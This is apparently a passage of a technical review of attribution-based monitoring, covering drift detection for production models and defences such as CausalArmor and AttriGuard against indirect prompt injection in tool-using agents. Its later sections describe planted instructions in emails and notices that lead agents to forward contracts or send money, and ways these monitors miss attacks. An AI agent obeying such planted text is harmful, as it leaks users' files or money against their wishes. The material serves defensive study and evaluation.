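AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates this with an imaginary college admissions model. In the training data, the importance scores are 0.70 for the SAT (an entrance exam), 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the order. The numerator of the NDCG is $0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715$ and the denominator is $0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040$. This gives an NDCG of 0.69, and the monitor raises an alert.

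The same training scores give these results for every possible live ranking:

| Live ranking | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, grades, class rank | 1.00 | No |
| SAT, class rank, grades | 0.94 | No |
| Grades, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| Grades, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, SAT, grades | 0.71 | Yes |
| Class rank, grades, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

The SAT can lose first place without an alert. The sizes of the live attributions affect the NDCG only through their order. If the SAT's importance fell from 0.70 to 0.21 and the importance of grades fell from 0.50 to 0.20, the NDCG would still be 1. In the loan example, job and income are equally important in training, so the NDCG is 1 in either order and the monitor could never raise an alert.

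Google's monitor, as Taly and Sato describe it, instead compares each feature's average absolute attribution with the same average from training. This detects changes in the size of attributions, and the difference is in the same units as the model's score, but the operator has to choose a threshold for each feature.

An alert from Amazon's monitor doesn't name the feature that changed. The sample alert in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* contains only a combined score, and is worded as if 0.76 were above the threshold of 0.9. AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis* lists the importance figures that the service publishes for each feature, and an operator has to check these to find the cause.

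### The explanation shift detector

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, compare whole attributions instead of rankings. They train a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones:

1. Compute SHAP values for validation cases, which come from the same source as the training data but which the model has not seen. Label them 0.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new cases and label them 1.
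3. Train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, on half of these labelled attributions.
4. Measure its AUROC on the other half. A value well above 0.5 means that the attributions have changed.

The second classifier's coefficients then show which features' attributions changed. None of these steps needs the true labels of the new cases.

Suppose a model has learned to output its first feature and ignore its second. If the second feature's average rises, a monitor of inputs raises an alarm, but the predictions stay the same and the second feature's SHAP value is still zero. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 50,000 cases, in which they raised an irrelevant feature by 1. Statistical tests found a change in the inputs and none in the predictions or attributions. (With conditional replacement, the zero isn't guaranteed.)

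For the opposite case, take a model that adds two features. In training, the first is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the live data they have swapped ranges:

| | Training | Live |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Second feature | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, average 2 | 1 to 3, average 2 |
| Attribution of first feature | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
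| Attribution of second feature | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Each feature's attribution is its distance from its training average. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so monitoring the outputs would not detect the change, but the second classifier can perfectly separate the new attributions from the old ones. Monitoring the inputs would also detect the change, because both features are now outside their old ranges.

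The example works only if the model keeps adding correctly outside the ranges in its training data, as a linear model does. A model made of decision trees would give every live case the same prediction, about 2, and output monitoring would detect the change. Mougan and colleagues write that they used a decision-tree model in their simulations, but they report unchanged predictions for this example, so they may have used a linear model for it.

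Completeness implies that two cases with different predictions must have different attributions. A monitor of attributions therefore has all the information in the outputs, but it may detect a given change less reliably than a monitor of outputs because it has to find the change among more numbers.

### Tests against monitors of inputs and outputs

In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts the product of two features. The correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2, while each kept its own distribution. Separate tests on the two features did not detect the change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but tests on the SHAP values did, with p-values around $10^{-150}$.

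A monitor of outputs would have done about as well. For a product of two independent features that each average zero, knowing one feature alone doesn't change the expected output, so each feature's SHAP value is half the prediction:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the average prediction rises from 0 to 0.2 and each average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. Testing the attributions is the same as testing the prediction divided by two.

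In a harder version, Mougan and colleagues added a third feature to the product and gradually raised the correlation of the other two from 0 to 1. The third feature's variation hides some of the change in the predictions, but the attributions keep that variation separate. They also trained models to predict income using US census data from white people, without race as an input, then increased the share of Black people in the new data.

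The table gives the correlation coefficient between each monitor's score and the size of the shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match those in the other.

| Monitor | Simulation | Census, logistic regression | Census, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
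| Attributions, second classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attributions, NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, second classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Outputs, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Outputs, second classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The explanation shift detector did well in all three columns, and much better than Amazon's ranking score. But the Wasserstein distance between old and new outputs did almost as well in the first two and equally well in the third, and it needs no attributions. On the census data, the test of inputs was at least as good. The classifier on inputs may have failed in the simulation because it was too simple. A logistic regression on the raw features mainly detects changes in their averages, which a change in correlation doesn't affect.

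A monitor can also get a high coefficient from a steady but weak response. If its score rose from 0.50 to 0.51 in a straight line, its coefficient would be 1.00. In another comparison on census data, with various models and second classifiers, the detector's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.63. Such small differences can be real in a large batch, but they are weak evidence about any one person's attributions.

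The experiments measure the size of the shift, not the number of extra errors. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy.

The clearer advantage of comparing attributions is that it shows an engineer which features to investigate, which a distance between outputs can't do. In one experiment, an income model trained on 2014 data from California was applied to 2018 data from several places. The attributions had changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth. For a model that predicted employment, the main reason for the change in Puerto Rico was citizenship.

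### Failures that leave attributions unchanged

Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so if neither changes, the attributions stay the same even when the correct answers change (concept shift). In an example from Nigenda and colleagues, mortgage interest rates fall, so people can afford larger loans on the same income, but a model trained before the fall keeps refusing those loans. If the same kinds of people apply, comparing inputs, outputs or attributions over time can't reveal the problem.

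Mougan and colleagues show that an operator with new labels can detect concept shift by training a new model on them and comparing its SHAP values with the old model's. But the operator can also use those labels to measure the old model's accuracy without training a new model. Comparing the SHAP values would then help explain any drop in accuracy.

A model can also fail because of a feature it ignores. Taly and Sato describe a task in which the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and a model that just outputs the first feature. In the training data the second feature is always 0, so the model is always right. If the second feature is always 1 in the live data, the model is always wrong, but the first feature's attributions don't change and the second's stay at zero. Monitoring the inputs would reveal the shift immediately. Attribution monitoring raises no alarm when an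 ignored feature shifts, which avoids false alarms if the feature is irrelevant but hides a complete failure if it is relevant. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring inputs as well.

### False alarms

A harmless change can raise an alarm. For example, the model that adds two features is as accurate after the swap as before if the correct answer is still the sum, even though its attributions have changed completely.

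In the 2026 conference paper *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral found something similar in a simulated data stream that switched between stable and unstable periods. They trained boosted trees and a small neural network on examples of every kind of instability, then tracked both models over nine later windows. The AUROC for telling stable from unstable periods stayed between 0.93 and 1.00, but the SHAP values for unstable periods rose and fell as different disturbances recurred. An alarm triggered by changes in attributions could have gone off repeatedly while the models worked well.

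Frequent testing adds false alarms that occur by chance. An operator who tests for drift every hour and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time will get 1.2 false alarms a day on average, and has a 71% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Testing 20 features separately every hour would raise the average to 24 a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the operator would have to accept a chance of only about 1 in 10,000 on each of the 480 tests, and would then miss more small changes.

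Amazon's threshold of 0.90 doesn't correspond to any particular false-alarm rate. It is the same whether an hour has 50 decisions or 50,000, although chance alone can reorder the features in a small batch. With large batches, statistical tests detect differences too small to matter. For input data, Nigenda and colleagues therefore test whether a difference exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of whether one exists.

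Daily routines can also look like drift, because people use services differently in the morning and at night. Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024), who monitor advertising models at Meta, found in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* that comparing with the same hour on the previous day was less noisy than comparing with the previous hour.

### What alerts have caught in deployed systems

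The best-known success comes from Google. According to Taly and Sato, the engineer Claudiu Gruia received an alert in October 2019 that one feature had lost importance in a model that recommends content to billions of users. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Another team's infrastructure migration had left the feature's value missing in many cases. Gruia retrained the model, which then relied on two other features instead, and the loss of quality disappeared.

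The incident shows that an attribution alert can lead to a useful repair, although a count of missing values could have revealed the same fault without attributions. The account comes from an article that promotes Google's monitoring product and gives no figures for accuracy, false alarms or missed failures.

Amazon's evidence is weaker on this point. Nigenda and colleagues, writing after more than two years of production use, say attribution drift may be an early sign of lost accuracy, but they don't measure how often it is one. Their case study tests alarms for bias instead. They also describe two problems with loan models that the service detected without using attributions. A check on input data showed that a bank had made the applicant's age optional, and a comparison with true labels revealed the effect of falling interest rates.

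Meta has published measurements, but its system starts from a different signal, a gap between the predicted and actual number of clicks. Once that gap shows that something is wrong, Vishnampet and colleagues use attributions to find the broken feature among the many that a model uses. They need to find it quickly because these models keep learning from their own results. If a corrupted feature makes an advertisement look too attractive, the system shows that advertisement more often, and the resulting data are used to train the next version of the model.

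The method takes up to 10,000 cases from before the anomaly and 10,000 from during it, replaces one feature at a time with a default value, and measures how much the prediction changes. For a model with 1,000 features, this takes about 20 million runs. A feature's importance is the median size of its effect multiplied by the share of cases in which it has an effect. An expert then sees the 30 features whose importance changed most.

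Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on 11 cases, ten simulated and one based on a real fault. The 30 features it ranked highest in each case included 15 of the 22 corrupted features overall (68%), and at least one in every case. They compared it with ranking features by the change in their correlation with the prediction, but reported results for that ranking on only ten cases. The correlation ranking found at least one corrupted feature in five of those cases and 7 of the 20 corrupted features overall (35%), while the attribution method found 13 of the same 20.

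Finding one corrupted feature is often enough, since features that break together usually have a common cause. But no case had more than four corrupted features, so at least 26 of the 30 features on each list were false leads. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to check each input directly for changes. In the case based on a real fault, two inputs had become about 30,000 times too large. They rose to first and second place in importance, but a simple limit on their size would probably have caught them too. The paper reports that Meta has deployed a system that analyses importance continuously, but it doesn't give the number of real faults the system has found or how long experts spend on false leads.

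AWS closed its attribution monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can still use it. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* and *Clarify availability change*, the closure applies to both Model Monitor and Clarify, the service that computes its SHAP values, and neither will get new features. The ready-made replacements focus on inputs and accuracy. One raises an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted, and another when accuracy falls below 0.80 once labels arrive. Customers who want attribution alerts can add them with the free SHAP library. AWS doesn't explain the closure or report what the attribution alerts caught, so the closure isn't evidence that they failed.

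## Tracing a language model's output to passages in its input

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability, so choosing the next token is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. Choosing a tool, such as "search the inbox" or "send an email", is also a classification, because the model does it by writing the tool's name. Attribution methods can therefore also be applied to language models, using sentences, documents or messages in the input as features.

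The quantity to explain is usually the probability of a whole response $R$, given a context $C$ and a question $Q$. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

An attribution of this kind identifies the passages that led the model to write a statement, whereas a citation identifies text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the result, but an attribution should still identify the misread sentence.

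### ContextCite: removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME's approach to this problem:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make copies of the context in which each sentence stays with probability 1/2. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Run the model on each copy and record $f(v)$, the probability it now gives to the original response.
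4. Convert each probability to log-odds and use the Lasso to fit a linear model with few non-zero weights:

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of sentence $i$. To explain a single statement in the response, the method uses the probability of that statement given everything the model wrote before it.

ContextCite takes its random removals and sparse linear model from LIME, but it gives every copy the same weight, however much text is missing, so there is no kernel width to choose. It often needs only 32 samples, whereas LIME's software draws 5,000 for a text. In one example, 32 samples were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two of them mattered much to the response. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

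Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attributions based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. The test favours ContextCite somewhat, because it measures the effect of removing text, which ContextCite's linear model is fitted to predict.

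The linear model can fail when several sentences contain the same information. Suppose a birth year appears in five sentences and the language model answers correctly as long as at least one of them remains. If the linear model predicts the probability itself, each sentence gets a weight of only 1/16, the same weight LIME gives each of five image patches when a detector needs all five.

Attributions can also help check answers. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest for an answer and asked it whether the answer was correct. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than giving it the whole context. But the method took 256 runs per answer, and the researchers did not compare it with using the probability of the answer itself, which takes almost no computation.

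### Finding instructions planted in a document

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a language model will read. If the model follows them, the passage that contains them should get a high attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on three sets of documents with planted instructions:

| Model | How the attack was made | Cases | Planted text ranked first |
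|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | By hand | 20 | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | By automatic search | 22 | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | By automatic search | 91 | 99% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 95% roughly matches the average over all 133 cases, most of which come from the set with the best result.

These figures don't include a false-alarm rate. Every document, including a harmless one, has a top-ranked sentence, so a monitor needs another rule to decide when a high attribution is suspicious. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. The model refused even without the planted text, so the attribution was probably right.

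### CausalArmor: comparing the user's influence with the outside text's

The risk is greater for agents, language models that can use tools, because a planted instruction can make them send money or leak files. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compares how much the user's request and each piece of outside text contribute to an agent's proposed action. The check runs only before privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing something, and only if the agent has read outside text.

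For an action $Y$ that is $|Y|$ tokens long, the influence of a piece of text $X$ is the drop in log-probability per token when $X$ is removed from the context $C$:

$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

The monitor flags a piece of outside text $S$ if its influence exceeds that of the user's request $U$, less a margin $\tau$:

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

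With the default $\tau = 0$, this means the outside text has more influence than the user. A larger $\tau$ flags more text.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's email. One message, apparently from a supplier, says that an invoice is due on Friday and tells the assistant to forward a contract to an outside address. The assistant proposes to forward it, in an action of 20 tokens. With made-up numbers, the check might look like this:

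| Text removed | Log-probability of forwarding the file | Influence per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | |
| User's request | −3 | 0.05 |
| Colleague's email | −2.2 | 0.01 |
| Supplier's email | −42 | 2.00 |
| Newsletter | −2 | 0 |

Only the supplier's email has more influence than the request, so the monitor flags it. CausalArmor uses a second language model to delete the instruction from the email and keep the facts, such as the invoice's due date. It also hides the reasoning that the assistant wrote after reading the email. The assistant then chooses its action again, and this time it should write the summary.

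Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table compares it with PromptArmor, which has a language model clean everything the tools return. The ranges cover three styles of attack, and the last column gives the time relative to an agent with no defence:

| Agent's model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Time on harmless tasks |
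|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 7.1–32.5% | 53.6% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0–0.6% | 41.2% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 0.4–0.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 2.3–19.0% | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0% | 74.2% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 0–0.5% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 5.1–8.9% | 92.8% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0.1–0.3% | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 0–0.1% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

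Cleaning everything stops about as many attacks as CausalArmor does, so the attributions mainly save time and reduce damage to harmless tasks. Two of the three models still completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer harmless tasks with CausalArmor than with no defence. On a harder benchmark, where another language model wrote the attacks while following the conversation, CausalArmor cut the attacks' success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%.

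Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds within $T$ steps, if there are $m$ possible harmful actions:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot m \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here $\beta$ is how much higher the model's log-probability is for the right action than for any harmful one after the flagged text is removed, and $\gamma$ is how much the cleaned text adds to that difference. With 10 steps and 5 harmful actions, the limit falls below 1% only if $\beta+\gamma$ is at least 8.5, which makes the right action about 5,000 times as probable as any harmful one. The proof assumes that the cleaning works, but the paper gives only indirect evidence for this.

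### A specification about sources

CausalArmor's rule specifies which source may cause an action, so it doesn't have to define which action is correct. Nobody can write a general rule for the correct reply to an email, just as nobody can write one for which pixels show a pedestrian. A monitor can check each term in CausalArmor's rule because the agent's software tracks which text came from the user and which from a tool, the operator lists the privileged actions, and the influences are differences between log-probabilities.

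The rule covers only one kind of failure. If the assistant misreads the user's request and attaches the wrong contract, the request may still have the most influence, in which case the monitor raises no alarm. The rule also uses influence as a substitute for permission, and the two can differ.

CaMeL enforces a stricter kind of specification without attributions. It plans an agent's steps before it processes any outside text, and can enforce rules such as "recipients must come from the user". *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but an agent based on Gemini 2.5 completed 38% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 58% without a defence. Under attack, the average time per task rose from 11 to 165 seconds.

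### When a legitimate task looks like an attack

A user may ask an assistant to send Dana a contract at the address in her latest email. The user has authorised the message, but the assistant can't write it without Dana's email, which therefore has a large influence. If the user had typed the same address into the request, the email would hardly matter:

| Where the address comes from | Influence of request | Influence of Dana's email | Flagged at $\tau = 0$ |
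|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 1.2 | 0.1 | No |
| Dana's email | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but the changes are close to the averages that Ahad, Hossain and colleagues measured with a Llama model in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026). They built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one detail changed. Moving the detail from the request to a tool's output made the action look more like an attack in all 24. On average, this moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

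CausalArmor's paper doesn't report how often its rule flags harmful and harmless actions. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the published description and measured this on their cases:

| Model that computes influence | Threshold | Unauthorised actions flagged | Matching authorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | $\tau = 0$ | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | $\tau = 0$ | 91.7% | 72.9% |
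| Llama-3.3-70B | Set for no false alarms | 25.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Set for no false alarms | 37.5% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate is very high, but it would be lower in a normal mix of tasks, because the researchers chose cases that depend on outside text. A false alarm also does limited damage in CausalArmor, because the cleaning step can leave Dana's address in place and the assistant can propose the same message again. That may be why agents still completed most harmless tasks on AgentDojo. They would do much worse on these tasks if a monitor blocked every flagged action.

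AttriGuard tries to separate information from commands. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent on a rewritten version of the outside text. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report ..." The rewriting would preserve Dana's address but should make the agent much less likely to follow a command. AttriGuard allows the call if the rerun produces the same call, or one that a second model judges consistent with the user's task. Otherwise it blocks the call.

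In He and colleagues' tests, no attack from a fixed set succeeded against AttriGuard. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average 17% of the time with Gemini 2.5 and 15% with Llama 3.3. When He and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt to AttriGuard, the rates were 7% and 10% respectively. They left out tasks in which the user hands the decision over completely, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". In those cases, tracing an action to text in the file can't show whether it is an attack, because the user has authorised whatever the file contains.

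Ahad and colleagues got less favourable results with AttriGuard on their matched cases. It blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A blocked agent can try again, however, and when they ran complete tasks with conflicting instructions in the outside text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24% of runs without AttriGuard and 3% with it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks of an unauthorised action, but after none of the nine blocks of an authorised one.

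*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution only to choose which passages to check. It selects those that get the most attention weight when the agent writes its action. A second language model checks them against written rules, one of which allows harmless instructions that the task requires. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%.

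In the matched cases where the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. Where the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 of each. Those alarms may be correct by AgentWatcher's standard, since it is designed to detect planted instructions, but they would still stop an agent that had ignored the instructions and was doing what the user asked.

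### Causes that are spread out or indirect

CausalArmor removes one piece of text at a time, so it can underestimate the influence of information that appears in several places. If two emails contain the date of a meeting, removing either one leaves the date in the other, so both get an influence near zero. *ActGuard* (2026) merges passages with nearly the same meaning before it scores them. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring groups of passages together, for example with approximate Shapley values, which would take more runs. In their tests, one passage usually had a dominant influence at the moment of the harmful action, even in multi-step attacks.

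Attribution can also miss a source when the model reasons at length between reading the input and acting. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from its own previous sentence. Similarly, an agent's notes can preserve the influence of an email after the email is no longer in the context.

Kim and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase. The notice also contained a planted demand for payment. The cleaning step removed the demand, but the agent had already written in its reasoning that the payment was necessary, and it sent the money. When CausalArmor hid that reasoning as well, the agent went back to updating the rent. Across all their tests, hiding the reasoning reduced the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%. *AgentSentry*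 (2026) also deals with outside text that influences an agent for several steps before the agent acts.

### The cost of repeated runs and the cheaper alternatives

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original response, though its runs can happen in parallel. This much computation may be acceptable when a person wants to check one statement, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and checking each one would repeat it.

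CausalArmor reduces computation by checking only privileged actions and by using a smaller model to compute the influences. With ten pieces of outside text, it needs 12 versions of the context, which a graphics processor can handle as one batch. The smaller model can be different from the agent's own, so the method also works for agents whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. CausalArmor stopped nearly all attacks when this model had more than 12 billion parameters, but missed more with smaller ones. AttriGuard reruns the agent itself before every tool call, and tasks took about three times as long (32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini 2.5).

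The alternatives that need the least compute are small classifiers that read the outside text and never look at the agent's action. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from 0% to over 90% for many of these classifiers on harmless tool outputs. On AgentDojo's harmless outputs, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% and PIGuard 29.5%, while Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% and Horizon-Labs none. Kim and colleagues compared CausalArmor with ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, so part of its advantage over classifiers may come from which ones they chose. A fairer test would use a classifier that rarely raises false alarms and still catches attacks, both alone and as the trigger for CausalArmor's cleaning step.
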